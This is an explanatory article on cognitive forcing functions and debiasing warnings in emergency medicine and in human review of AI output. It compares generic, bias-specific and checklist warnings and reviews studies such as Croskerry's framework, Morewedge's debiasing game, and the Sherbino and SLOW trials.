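# Generic and specific warnings against cognitive bias in the oversight of AI decisions

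## What cognitive forcing is and what makes a warning generic or specific

A cognitive forcing function is a rule, question or interface step that makes a decision maker pause and check before settling on an answer. Emergency physicians adopted the idea in the early 2000s as a defence against cognitive biases, which are habits of thought that cause predictable errors of judgment. Researchers have since tried many versions on doctors and medical students, and more recently on people who review AI output and on AI models themselves. Some versions are just advice to think again. Others name one particular bias, or list the diagnoses a doctor should consider for one complaint. The practical question is how much a warning must contain to improve decisions.

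Suppose a man falls from a ladder and lands on his feet. An X-ray shows a broken heel bone, so the doctor splints the foot, gives him crutches and sends him home. The man has also crushed a vertebra in his lower back, an injury known to occur with a broken heel after a fall from a height. The doctor missed it because he stopped looking once he had found the first fracture.

Suppose a physician is reviewing the output of a diagnostic AI model for a patient with severe pain in one flank, vomiting and blood in the urine. The model diagnoses a kidney stone, with a stated confidence of 96%, and the physician accepts the diagnosis. The patient actually has a dissecting aneurysm, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, which can cause the same symptoms and kill within hours.

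Doctors have names for these mistakes. In *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (2002), the emergency physician Pat Croskerry listed thirty biases, with advice on avoiding each. The doctor with the X-ray showed search satisficing, which means stopping a search once something turns up. Doctors also do this when they treat a poisoning and never ask whether the patient swallowed a second drug. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it, as the reviewer did in settling on a kidney stone without a scan. Anchoring means fixing on an early impression and adjusting it too little when new information arrives. For example, a physician reads "anxiety" in the triage nurse's note and still believes it after the patient's oxygen level has dropped. Availability means judging something likely because it comes readily to mind, so a physician whose last headache patient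 had bleeding around the brain suspects the same in the next one.

The bandwagon effect is the tendency to adopt an opinion because many other people hold it. It is not among Croskerry's thirty biases, but it matters a good deal in work on AI. A consultant may agree with a diagnosis because three colleagues have already signed it, and an AI model grading two essays may favour one because of a line in its instructions about which essay most readers preferred. A reviewer who accepts wrong AI advice shows over-reliance, also called automation bias.

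These labels overlap. Croskerry notes that anchoring can lead to premature closure, and the kidney stone error could be an example of either, or of over-reliance. Workload makes the biases even harder to tell apart. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes how clinicians with more hypotheses than their working memory can hold become more likely to close early and less sensitive to evidence against the hypothesis they favour. So anyone who writes a warning against a single bias in a case has already made a judgment about what went wrong.

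Here is how five kinds of warning might read in the two cases.

| Kind of warning | For the doctor with the X-ray | For the reviewer of the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Generic warning | "Bias can affect any diagnosis. Think again before you discharge the patient." | "Bias can affect any review. Think again before you accept the answer." |
| Bias-specific warning | "Doctors tend to stop searching once they have found something." | "Reviewers tend to accept an AI's advice even when it is wrong." |
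| List warning | "Watch for anchoring, availability, premature closure and search satisficing." | "Watch for anchoring, over-reliance, premature closure and the bandwagon effect." |
| Content-specific checklist | "After a fall onto the heels, check the other heel, the knees, the hips and the lower spine." | "For flank pain with blood in the urine, consider a stone, a kidney infection and an aortic aneurysm." |
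| Forcing procedure | "Before discharge, write down one more injury this fall could have caused, and how you ruled it out." | "Enter your own diagnosis. The AI's answer will then appear." |

Only the checklists mention the spine or the artery. A doctor who never learned that a broken heel can go with a broken back gets little from the other wordings, except perhaps a moment to look it up. But the heel checklist is no use for the next patient, who has a headache, while the generic warning applies to every patient. This rough trade-off goes back to the beginnings of the idea.

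### Croskerry's three levels

An emergency physician may be responsible for ten patients at a time and, by Croskerry's estimate, makes thousands of decisions in a shift. Nobody can reason through every one, so physicians take shortcuts, such as matching the patient to a familiar pattern or choosing the obvious explanation. These shortcuts usually work, and Croskerry does not want to abolish them. He proposes rules that physicians learn in advance and apply at the points where a shortcut tends to fail. To counter search satisficing, for instance, a physician who has just found something should immediately ask "Is there anything else to be found?" and search again, while one who has found nothing should ask whether the search was in the right place.

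The following year, in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Croskerry sorted such rules into three levels: universal, generic and specific. All of them depend on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

Universal strategies apply to any decision. One example is the question "What else might this be?", which Croskerry recommends asking when everyone seems to be converging on the same diagnosis.

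Generic strategies apply across many kinds of case but have a more definite purpose. Croskerry's example is "rule out worst-case scenario". For most complaints, an emergency physician keeps in mind about five diagnoses that would be disastrous to miss and rules them out before sending the patient home. For chest pain, he lists unstable angina, a heart attack, a tear in the aorta, a collapsed lung under pressure and inflammation of the sac around the heart. The strategy is generic because it also works for headaches and belly pain, with different diagnoses. The question about a second finding also seems generic, since it applies to fractures, poisonings and splinters in a wound.

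Specific strategies deal with known pitfalls in particular clinical situations. UMEM Educational Pearls, a series of teaching notes from emergency physicians at the University of Maryland, mentions the classic pitfall of mistaking a head injury for drunkenness in its summary of the 2003 paper. A specific strategy for that pitfall might be to check for head injury in every patient who seems drunk. The Rheumatologist, a magazine for specialists in joint disease, gives other examples of specific strategies. An emergency team may order the same blood test, heart tracing and chest X-ray for every deteriorating adult with chest pain, and a rheumatologist may check thyroid function in every patient with suspected muscle inflammation. Few of those patients will have a thyroid problem, but the test is cheap and checking everyone catches nearly all who do.

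Most cognitive forcing strategies compel less than their name suggests. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes how widely their degree of force can vary. At one extreme, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that no nurse can inject one by mistake. Explicit if-then rules are less forceful, and encouragement is the least forceful. Cognitive forcing functions in the paper's sense depend on a clinician consciously applying the rule, so a clinician who is tired or sure of the answer can skip it. An interface that hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has entered one is closer to the potassium example. It can force the reviewer to type something, but the reviewer may not think hard before typing.

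### Two meanings of "specific"

In Croskerry's scheme, "specific" refers to a clinical situation. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) makes nearly the same distinction, separating strategies for error-prone situations in general from strategies for one clinical context. Most studies of AI instead call a warning specific if it names a particular bias and generic if it doesn't.

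The same text can be specific in one usage and generic in the other. A prompt that describes the bandwagon effect to an AI model before it grades an answer would count as specific in an AI study. By Croskerry's standard it is generic, because it applies equally to an essay, a legal argument and a piece of code. Conversely, the standard set of tests for chest pain is as specific as anything in Croskerry's scheme, but it would not count as specific in an AI study because it doesn't mention any bias.

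A warning can be specific because it names a bias, because it applies to only one kind of case, or both. "Beware of bias" does neither. "Beware of search satisficing" names a bias and fits any case. "In chest pain, exclude a tear in the aorta" fits one kind of case and names no bias. "When a patient smells of alcohol, do not anchor on drunkenness; examine the head" does both. The terms "bias-specific warning" and "content-specific checklist" separate the two meanings. Without some such distinction, the statement that specific warnings work better than generic ones is close to useless. A physician might take it as a reason to write checklists for chest pain, and an AI developer as a reason to add the names of biases to a prompt, even though evidence for one of these measures is not evidence for the other.

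A generic warning can easily become specific. Croskerry's worst-case rule, for example, is generic when a physician applies it from habit. If a hospital prints the five chest pain diagnoses on a card, the card is a content-specific checklist, and the physician no longer needs to remember all five.

### The name, the facts and the action

A warning may name an error, give facts about the type of case, or describe an action to carry out. These help in different ways, if they help at all, and some of the confusion about warnings comes from treating them as the same thing.

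A warning that names a bias helps people who can recognise the error in their own thinking, decide that it applies now, and work out what to do about it, which is hard in the middle of the mistake. A warning that gives facts helps people who lack them or have forgotten them, though researchers disagree about how far missing knowledge, rather than bias, accounts for diagnostic errors. If a warning specifies an action, people can take it without diagnosing their own thinking. For example, a doctor can ask "Is there anything else to be found?" after every fracture without having heard of search satisficing.

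In practice, warnings mix these ingredients. Teaching material from SAEM, the American society for academic emergency medicine, repeats a saying that the most commonly missed fracture is the second one, which combines a fact about a type of case with an implied action. One mnemonic in The Rheumatologist prompts doctors to ask whether the patient belongs to a group that attracts bias, such as people with mental illness, whether a heart attack or sepsis is possible, and whether two diagnoses might explain the symptoms better than one. If doctors who used the mnemonic made fewer errors, nobody could tell which part had helped. Researchers can find out only by comparing warnings that differ in one ingredient.

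Adding more cautions doesn't obviously help either, because some of them conflict. First10EM's *Cognitive errors in medicine* (2015), a series for emergency physicians by J. Morgenstern, recommends listing the most serious, most probable, most interesting and most treatable diagnosis for each patient. Morgenstern admits that a doctor can't stick strictly to the most common diseases and also avoid backing away from rare ones. Croskerry's catalogue also contains both a bias towards doing something and a bias towards doing nothing, and a doctor warned of both by name still has to decide whether to treat the patient.

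### How researchers test a warning

A convincing test begins with paired cases, two versions of a case that differ only in whether the trigger for a bias is present. To study the bandwagon effect, a researcher might write up a patient twice and add to one version a line saying that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis. To study over-reliance, reviewers might see the flank pain patient either with the AI's wrong answer or with no answer. If people do equally badly on both versions, the case was too hard for them and the trigger made no difference. If they do worse when the trigger is present, the difference measures the bias. Each person should see only one version of a case, because they would remember it when they saw the other. Researchers can give an AI model both versions in separate sessions, which makes the experiment much cheaper to run on models than on doctors.

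The test also needs a control group that judges the same cases without the warning. Ideally, this group reads neutral text of the same length, because any interruption might make people more careful.

In a clean case, the bias is not at work and a sound first judgment should stand. The doctor's clean case is a patient with a broken heel and nothing else wrong, and the reviewer's is a patient who has the kidney stone the AI suggested. Clean cases reveal overcorrection, in which the warning causes someone to change a sound judgment to avoid a bias that wasn't there. One trial in a summary by BestBETs, a collection of evidence reviews for emergency medicine, measured this by counting the false diagnoses students made in cases with no second diagnosis to find. Overcorrection can also lead to unnecessary tests without a wrong diagnosis. First10EM gives the example of a doctor who asks "what else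 can this be?" about every patient with classic asthma and orders X-rays and CT scans that none of them needs. Croskerry concedes that the worst-case rule, which errs on the side of caution, can also use up resources.

A warning's effect on cases without bias matters because new errors there can offset its benefit. Suppose doctors judge 100 cases, and bias affects 20 of them. With a warning, they get 6 more of those 20 right but 4 more of the other 80 wrong, for a net gain of 2 correct judgments.

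| | Number of cases | Right without the warning | Right with the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased cases | 20 | 8 | 14 | +6 |
| Clean cases | 80 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| All cases | 100 | 80 | 82 | +2 |

A trial that used only biased cases would show a large gain, from 40% to 70% correct, but the gain across all cases is 2 in 100.

Even a trial with both clean and biased cases can make a warning look more effective than it is if the researchers look only at the gap in accuracy between them. For example, doctors might get 90% of the clean cases and 40% of the biased ones right without the warning, and 85% and 70% with it. The gap shrinks by 35 percentage points, from 50 to 15, but 5 of those points come from doctors doing worse on the clean cases, which this measure wrongly treats as a reduction in bias.

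The result also depends on how common the bias is. In this example, the warning leads doctors to correct 30% of biased cases and introduce errors in 5% of clean ones, so the gains and losses cancel out when one case in seven is biased. If one case in ten were biased, doctors would correct 3 cases in every 100 and introduce errors in 4.5. If half were biased, an easy proportion to choose when designing an experiment, they would correct 15 and introduce errors in 2.5, a net gain of 12.5.

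This reasoning treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine some do more harm than others. A hospital might accept four unnecessary scans to catch one torn artery, but it might not accept four unnecessary operations. The hospital would also need to know how often the bias affects judgments about its own patients to tell whether it is above or below the one-in-seven threshold, and experiments with invented cases can't provide that number.

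## How a warning could change a judgment: psychological accounts and laboratory tests

A warning can change a judgment only if the person warned acts on it. In *Mental contamination and mental correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke describe what people need to remove an unwanted influence from a judgment, such as the effect of a job applicant's race on an interviewer. Croskerry and colleagues apply similar conditions to doctors, who must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, and know its direction and strength. Even then, a doctor may be unable to give up their first conviction.

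A doctor who gives up a diagnosis has to know of another to replace it with, whereas an interviewer who has been too harsh can raise the rating by a point or two.

To correct his error himself, the doctor who splinted the broken heel and missed the crushed vertebra would have to complete five steps. He would have to notice that something may have distorted his judgment, identify it as the habit of stopping at the first finding, and want to correct it. He would also have to know to search further, and roughly how much further, since he can't X-ray the whole skeleton. Finally, he would have to know that the lower spine is a place to look. If he succeeds at each step four times in five, given that he has completed the ones before it, he corrects only about a third of such errors (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

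A generic warning that made noticing certain, and changed nothing else, would raise this to 0.41. The table shows the results if a bias-specific warning makes both noticing and identifying certain, which is a generous assumption, and if the doctor probably never learned about the spine. All the numbers are invented.

| | Notices | Identifies | Wants to correct | Knows direction and size | Knows a better answer | Corrects the error |
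|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the injury, no warning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Knows the injury, warning | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Probably doesn't know it, no warning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Probably doesn't know it, warning | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

For every 100 errors, the warning leads to 18 extra corrections by doctors who know the injury and about 2 by doctors who probably don't. Teaching the fact to the doctors who don't know it would lead to 29 extra corrections, even without the warning.

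The multiplication doesn't show that failures at different steps have different effects. If the doctor fails to notice a bias, the original error remains, but if he notices it and misjudges its size, he can introduce a new error. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) argues that people correct for the bias they believe they have, which may be larger than the real one or may not exist.

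### Faulty thinking or missing knowledge

Writers on emergency medicine disagree about which of these steps matters most. Both sides accept that doctors think by fast, automatic recognition and by slow, deliberate analysis, but they differ over what goes wrong.

On the bias account, the main problem is fast thinking. When one of its shortcuts fails, the doctor gets no signal that anything is wrong. Croskerry and colleagues therefore want doctors to learn to detect when a first impression needs overriding, and then to reason their way to alternatives. They point out that a person can give a biased answer while knowing how to reach the right one. For example, a doctor may still believe the triage nurse's note about anxiety after the patient's oxygen level has dropped, despite knowing what the drop could mean.

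Some biases also have little to do with medical facts. Doctors pick up attitudes towards people with psychiatric illness, or patients who keep coming back, from the colleagues they work with. Learning more about disease won't necessarily remove such an attitude, because the attitude affects how seriously the doctor takes the patient's symptoms in the first place.

Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, defend the knowledge account. The group includes Geoff Norman, who researches medical reasoning at McMaster University. They argue that fast thinking recognises a case by its likeness to earlier patients, while slow thinking recalls formal rules for cases that match nothing familiar. Both depend on what the doctor has stored in memory and how well it is organised, and the group attributes most errors to problems with this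 knowledge rather than to either kind of thinking. An experienced physician may be slower than a student at abstract puzzles but still diagnose better because of having seen thousands of patients.

Pelaccia and colleagues cite several studies in which extra time didn't help doctors make diagnoses, and others in which the quicker diagnoses were more accurate. Extra time ought to have helped if slow thinking corrects the errors of fast thinking. In one experiment, doctors judged heart tracings and chest X-rays as normal or abnormal after seeing them for between 175 milliseconds and one second. Accuracy was already about 70% to 83% and rose only slightly with longer viewing. In another, with times of up to 20 seconds, doctors who looked longer caught slightly more real abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, and overall accuracy hardly changed after the first five seconds.

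Pelaccia and colleagues conclude that teachers should give trainees many contrasting cases with feedback, and should not teach general reasoning or debiasing strategies. They cite an experiment in which students who practised on a mixture of heart tracings did about 50% better on a new test, and trials in which debiasing instruction failed to reduce clinicians' errors. Sílvia Mamede, who wrote the 2013 paper with Croskerry, worked on one of the studies that Pelaccia and colleagues cite against debiasing checklists, so the two sides are not entirely separate.

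The evidence on time is a weaker argument against bias than it seems. Quick diagnoses may be accurate because easy cases take less time. The experiments that controlled viewing time avoid this problem, but sorting images into normal and abnormal is different from doubting a diagnosis of kidney stone that one has already settled on. These results do, however, count against advising doctors to slow down without telling them anything more.

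The knowledge account also provides a good objection to the idea that deliberate thought works as a check. A doctor needs knowledge to spot the detail that doesn't fit and see that a first impression needs overriding. Bias can even work through careful thought. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment in which a pleasant mood made students favour an advertised product whether or not they had reason to think hard about it. In those who thought hard, the mood led to more favourable thoughts.

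Paired cases could narrow the dispute. Doctors who solve a case without a misleading note but miss it with one evidently had enough knowledge, so something else interfered. Defenders of the knowledge account could answer that with more experience, the right diagnosis would have come to mind despite the note. That may well be true, but a hospital can add a warning to a form much sooner than its doctors can gain years of experience. Anyone designing a warning therefore needs to know whether a few words can make people use knowledge they already have.

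### Considering the opposite

One classic experiment suggests that a warning can change a judgment if it describes an action to take. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two ways people protect an existing belief. One is to judge new evidence by whether it supports the belief. Someone who supports the death penalty, for example, may criticize flaws in a study that finds no deterrent effect and overlook the same flaws in a study that finds one. The other is to test an impression of a person by looking only for confirmation. Someone who suspects that a stranger is an extravert, for instance, may ask about parties and never about quiet evenings.

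In two experiments, the researchers told some participants to be fair and unbiased. They led others to consider the opposite, either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did.

Neither instruction named a bias, and both would fit any topic, so the result does not show that specific warnings work better than generic ones. "Be fair and unbiased" is a generic warning that states an aim without saying how to reach it, and people who already think they are being fair can agree with it and carry on as before. "Consider the opposite" gives a procedure that people can follow without believing that they are biased. Testing whether naming the bias helps would have required another group that read a description of the tendency to favour welcome evidence,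 with no suggestion of what to do about it.

The procedure shortens the chain to two steps, because people need only carry it out and know enough to find a good counterargument. If the probability of success is 0.8 for each step, it is 0.64 for both, nearly twice the 0.33 for the full chain. With the materials that made the opposite more prominent, people didn't even need to follow an instruction.

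Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later tried the procedure on experts in a real-world setting. They studied anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on a person's own estimate. Experts who listed arguments against the suggested number moved less towards it. In a further study, the effects of the number and the arguments were additive. This suggests that the arguments offset the anchor's effect without removing it. If so, they might also move an expert away from a suggested number that happened to be right.

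Their explanation of anchoring narrows the disagreement between the medical camps. A suggested number makes knowledge that agrees with it easier to recall, and listing objections makes contrary knowledge easier to recall. On this view, a bias is partly a failure to recall what one knows, so listing objections should do little for people who have no contrary knowledge.

### Training that has to carry over

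An instruction given during an experiment only has to work for the next few minutes, whereas training has to work weeks later, on different problems and without a reminder. Expertise often fails to carry over to different problems. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) mentions weather forecasters who judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident on general knowledge, and physicians who, like untrained patients, choose treatments differently depending on whether they hear survival rates or death rates.

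Morewedge and colleagues tested training with a 30-minute video and with computer games lasting about an hour each. In one of the games, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions designed to bring out particular biases. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player gets personal feedback and practice problems. The video defined the same biases and gave examples and advice, but no practice.

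The first experiment dealt with confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in a way that supports one's hypothesis), the fundamental attribution error (explaining someone's behaviour by their character when the situation explains it), and the bias blind spot (seeing oneself as less biased than one's peers). The second dealt with anchoring, judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, and assuming that other people think and feel as one does. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the game or the video and tested about 240 people in each experiment before and after training. Around 190 of them took another test two or three months later.

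| | Fall in bias score, same day | Fall in bias score, 2–3 months later | Score for recognising biases, same day (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, game | 46% | 35% | 59 |
| Experiment 1, video | 19% | 20% | 69 |
| Experiment 2, game | 32% | 24% | 63 |
| Experiment 2, video | 26% | 19% | 74 |

The last column is the most relevant to people who write warnings. People who watched the video became better at recognising biases and telling them apart, yet in the first experiment they reduced their own bias by less than half as much as people who played the game. Recognising a bias and avoiding it seem to be partly separate skills. The gap was smaller in the second experiment, and the video reduced anchoring as much as the game did. The game also took twice as long, so its advantage may come from the extra time as well as the practice.

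There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement in both groups could have come from taking a similar test twice, though each person saw a different version each time.

To test transfer, the researchers measured six forms of confirmation bias, three of which the game taught. Players improved about as much on the untaught forms as on the taught ones, and the improvement was still there two months later. This is encouraging, but the 2015 paper counts a well-known logic puzzle about turning over cards among the untaught tasks, while a later paper on the same game describes it as part of the lessons. Either way, all six were forms of a single bias that the players had just studied.

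That later paper, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), tested the detective game at a business school in Paris. Students played it as an optional extra. They also solved a case in an ordinary class, some before playing the game and some afterwards, and nobody told them the two were connected. In the case, which was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, they ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The likely winnings favoured racing, but two graphs, read together, showed that the engine would almost certainly fail at that temperature.

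In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, most of the 182 trained students (58.8%) still made the inferior choice, which was to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet trained. The journal's current abstract puts trained students at 19% less likely to make that choice. Some copies have 29%, which doesn't match the two percentages.

Students picked their own training sessions rather than being randomly assigned, and the keener ones may have gone early. Trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the difference in decisions remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores and for grades. It also held among the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, where 50% of those already trained and 86% of those not yet trained chose to race. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance.

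The students also had no clean case, in which racing was right, so the study can't distinguish better reasoning from greater caution. Trained students felt less confident in their decisions. This drop in confidence didn't account for the effect, but caution still could, because a person can be cautious without lacking confidence. In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, 1.45 on average against 2.07, but not reliably more arguments against it. The training may therefore have made them look less for support for the attractive option without making them consider the opposite much more. Or they may simply have written down reasons to fit a choice they had already made.

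Together, the two papers give fair evidence that about an hour of practice against one bias can help with a new problem involving the same bias. Neither tested a bias that the training had not covered, so they give no reason to expect that people trained against confirmation bias will anchor less. Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge co-wrote both papers, so a replication by another group would add considerably to the evidence.

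Much shorter training can also help when it explains how to solve the problem. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, in *Adieu Bias*, cite recent studies in which a short explanation of the correct strategy improved people's reasoning on such problems. This fits the knowledge account rather well, because the explanation gives people a method and doesn't depend on their noticing their own bias.

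### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is a particular problem for warnings that contain no procedure. A doctor who reads that doctors tend to stop searching once they have found something may agree entirely but think the warning applies to a colleague. Croskerry and colleagues note that even physicians who know that bias affects clinical judgment may not believe they are vulnerable to it, and they suspect that overconfidence is one of the most powerful obstacles to debiasing. A person who doesn't feel biased sees nothing to correct, so the process of correction stops early.

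Training can shrink the blind spot, at least as measured by test scores. In the 2015 experiment, the game reduced blind spot scores by nearly one standard deviation, and most of that reduction lasted two months. The video's effect was about half as large. In Paris, trained students averaged 0.88 on a similar scale, compared with 1.27 for untrained students.

These scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how people rate themselves against others, and the training had just taught the students that people underestimate their own bias. A student could learn to give a humbler answer without making better decisions. Neither study tested whether the students who became more modest were the same ones whose decisions improved.

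### Correcting too much

People who accept that a warning applies to them still have to judge how far to adjust, and they often judge badly. In a passage that Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* reproduces, Wilson and Brekke survey experiments that alerted people to a possible bias. The bias disappeared in some experiments, people adjusted too little or too much in others, and nothing changed in the rest. In a typical case of adjusting too much, an experimenter brings the idea of kindness to people's minds, and they then rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. If they realise that the idea came to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without the prompt.

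Petty and colleagues tested a bias-specific warning. Students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. The speaker had worked at the University of Michigan, a rival, and in an interview he either praised the Ohio State students or called them immature compared with those at Michigan. Just before giving their opinion of the exams, some students read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them.

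In the first experiment, with 120 students, those who read no instruction liked the proposal better when it came from the friendly speaker than when it came from the rude one. Among those who read the instruction, this preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. Half the students had read a speech with strong arguments and half a speech with weak ones, and the instruction did not change how much the strength of the arguments affected their judgments. So the students had adjusted their answers without examining the arguments more closely. A warning that works this way can improve the average judgment without changing the reasoning behind it.

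In the second experiment, the researchers gave some students good reason to read carefully by saying that the exams might start the following year. Without the instruction, the speaker's manners hardly affected these students. They rated the proposal at 9.00 after the friendly speech and 8.43 after the rude one, so there was almost no bias to remove. With the instruction, they overcorrected, and the rude speaker became the more persuasive of the two. The experiment had only 56 students in eight groups, about seven to a group, and should be repeated with more students before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

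Halfway through the planned sessions, Michigan beat a previously undefeated Ohio State football team. The researchers analysed the later sessions separately and found that the instruction had no effect in them. Students in these sessions reported making much less effort to set aside their feelings about the speaker, 4.9 on an 11-point scale compared with 7.5 before the match. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a dislike when it is very strong and seems justified to them.

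## Trials that taught clinicians about biases or reminded them

Medical schools began teaching students about cognitive bias before anyone had tested whether the lessons reduced diagnostic errors. Trials with doctors and medical students, like laboratory studies, have to measure whether people avoid a bias separately from whether they recognise it.

### A seminar on two biases

In a small first experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*, Sherbino, Yip and colleagues (2011) gave 56 senior medical students a 90-minute seminar during their emergency medicine placement. The students then diagnosed test cases, some similar to those in the seminar and some not. Forty-seven took the test straight away and nine took it two weeks later.

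Oliver, Oliver and Body (2017) report in *Poor evidence on whether teaching cognitive debiasing, or cognitive forcing strategies* that, on the immediate test, 64% of students looked for a second diagnosis in the similar cases and 55% did in the others. Where the right diagnosis was an uncommon one, 30% found it in the similar cases and 17% in the others. Of the nine students tested after two weeks, two looked for a second diagnosis in the similar cases and one did in the others.

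Sherbino and colleagues concluded that students applied and retained the strategies poorly. But the experiment had no control group to show whether 64% was high or low, and nine students were too few to measure forgetting.

The next trial had a control group. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) compared 145 final-year students at McMaster University who took the seminar with 46 who had the same 90 minutes for private study. The seminar taught search satisficing and availability by name. Students learned to monitor their own thinking, identify a possible bias and counter it, then practised on cases with feedback. The instructors also told them that each bias can occur in many contexts.

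More than three weeks later, the students' end-of-placement exam included six test cases among its 48 questions. The students learned only afterwards that these six did not count towards their marks.

| What the case tested | X-ray case | Heart-tracing case |
|---|---|---|
| Search satisficing | Broken hand bone and a dislocated fingertip | Heart attack and an irregular heartbeat |
| Availability | Lung abscess, easily mistaken for pneumonia | Inflamed sac around the heart, easily mistaken for a heart attack |
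| Oversearching | A child's fracture just above the elbow, and nothing else | A slow heartbeat, and nothing else |

The seminar therefore named the biases that the exam tested, and the outcome measure was accuracy. The two groups still did about equally well, and none of the differences below was statistically significant.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
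| Found the right one, among those who looked | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

In the oversearching cases, students named a second diagnosis at least as often even though there was nothing more to find. The first row therefore isn't good evidence that about half the students resisted the temptation to stop at the first finding. Nothing in the case led them to keep searching. They may have expected a catch, as students in exams do, and the answer box prompted them to enter more than one diagnosis.

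The oversearching cases also served as clean cases. Trained students oversearched slightly less than untrained ones, so there is no sign that the seminar caused overcorrection.

The trial's main weakness is that the researchers did not assign students to groups at random. The first eight placement groups took the seminar and the next three served as controls, until a curriculum redesign stopped recruitment. Trained students and controls came largely from different school years and may have differed in ability. In the oversearching cases, 77% of trained students but only 55% of controls got the one correct diagnosis. The seminar on bias might have helped students recognise a child's fracture, but it seems at least as likely that the controls knew less. If so, the comparison favoured the seminar, which makes the lack of benefit elsewhere more convincing.

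The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Sherbino and colleagues had a good chance of detecting only gains of 20 percentage points or more. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the result for uncommon diagnoses has a margin of error of up to 16 points either way. A medical school would gladly accept a 10-point improvement from a single seminar, but this trial would probably have missed it.

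The researchers also did not use paired cases. Almost every student named the common, wrong diagnosis in the availability cases, and fewer than half also named the right one. Perhaps pneumonia came to mind too easily, or perhaps the students had never learned what a lung abscess looks like on an X-ray. If they had never learned this, training about availability would not have helped, as defenders of the knowledge account would point out.

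Sherbino and colleagues suggest another explanation. Students may have too little experience to recognise diseases at a glance, so they already work through cases deliberately and a strategy for interrupting fast thinking makes little difference. If so, experienced doctors would gain more from the training. The effect of a single seminar may also wear off within three weeks.

### A reminder during the case

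*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) bears on both possibilities, because its trial gave qualified doctors a reminder while they were working. The reminder was a mnemonic, SLOW. The word is a reminder to slow down, and its letters stand for "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link", "Opposite" and "Worst case scenario". O'Sullivan and Schofield chose "Opposite" to counter anchoring and "Worst case scenario" to counter search satisficing. But the prompts don't name any bias, so SLOW is closer to a set of generic questions than to a bias-specific warning.

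Volunteers from the UK, Ireland and North America, ranging from medical students to senior doctors, solved ten short cases online. Each case was designed to trigger a particular bias, and a visible timer added some pressure. A computer randomly assigned half the volunteers to SLOW. This group read a brief introduction to SLOW and, after each case, had to complete an on-screen checklist of its prompts before continuing.

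The SLOW group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 fewer correct cases with SLOW to 0.45 more. That range excludes the gain O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for, one extra correct case in ten, even though they had wanted about 168 participants and ended with 76, or 74 by the count in their tables.

A more serious problem is that participants may not have used the tool. The researchers had to exclude about three-quarters of the 300 people who signed up, most of whom had quit after a question or two. Those who remained in the SLOW group took 1,472 seconds on average, compared with 1,359 in the control group. That is about 11 seconds more per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Eleven seconds is little time to read four prompts, let alone think about them, and the researchers wondered whether people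 had simply clicked through. Slowing down more might not have helped, given the studies in which extra time did not make doctors more accurate.

The cases limited how much improvement the trial could show. All but one of the 74 participants missed the case on base-rate neglect (ignoring how common a condition is), and 67 missed one on diagnostic momentum (growing more certain of a provisional diagnosis without new evidence). The SLOW group did better on the search satisficing case (38% correct against 24%) and worse on the overconfidence case (24% against 38%), but with 37 people in each group, neither difference is strong evidence of an effect.

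O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh hospital, who talked through the same cases. The first five worked without SLOW, and the others used it. People tended to decide at once what kind of problem they were facing. In a case of hidden infection, for example, one assumed the patient was seeking drugs and interpreted everything else to fit. SLOW led many of those who used it to reconsider the case from the beginning. The prompt to consider the opposite was particularly useful. Some kept a wrong diagnosis but added precautions to their plans that made serious harm less likely.

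The findings from the interviews and the trial are compatible. A doctor who wrongly sends a patient home with a diagnosis of muscle pain may still arrange a review the next morning that catches the error. The trial counted correct answers, so it could easily have missed this benefit. The interviewees also worked through the prompts in front of a researcher, while the online volunteers could ignore the prompts. Talking aloud may itself have made the interviewees reason more carefully.

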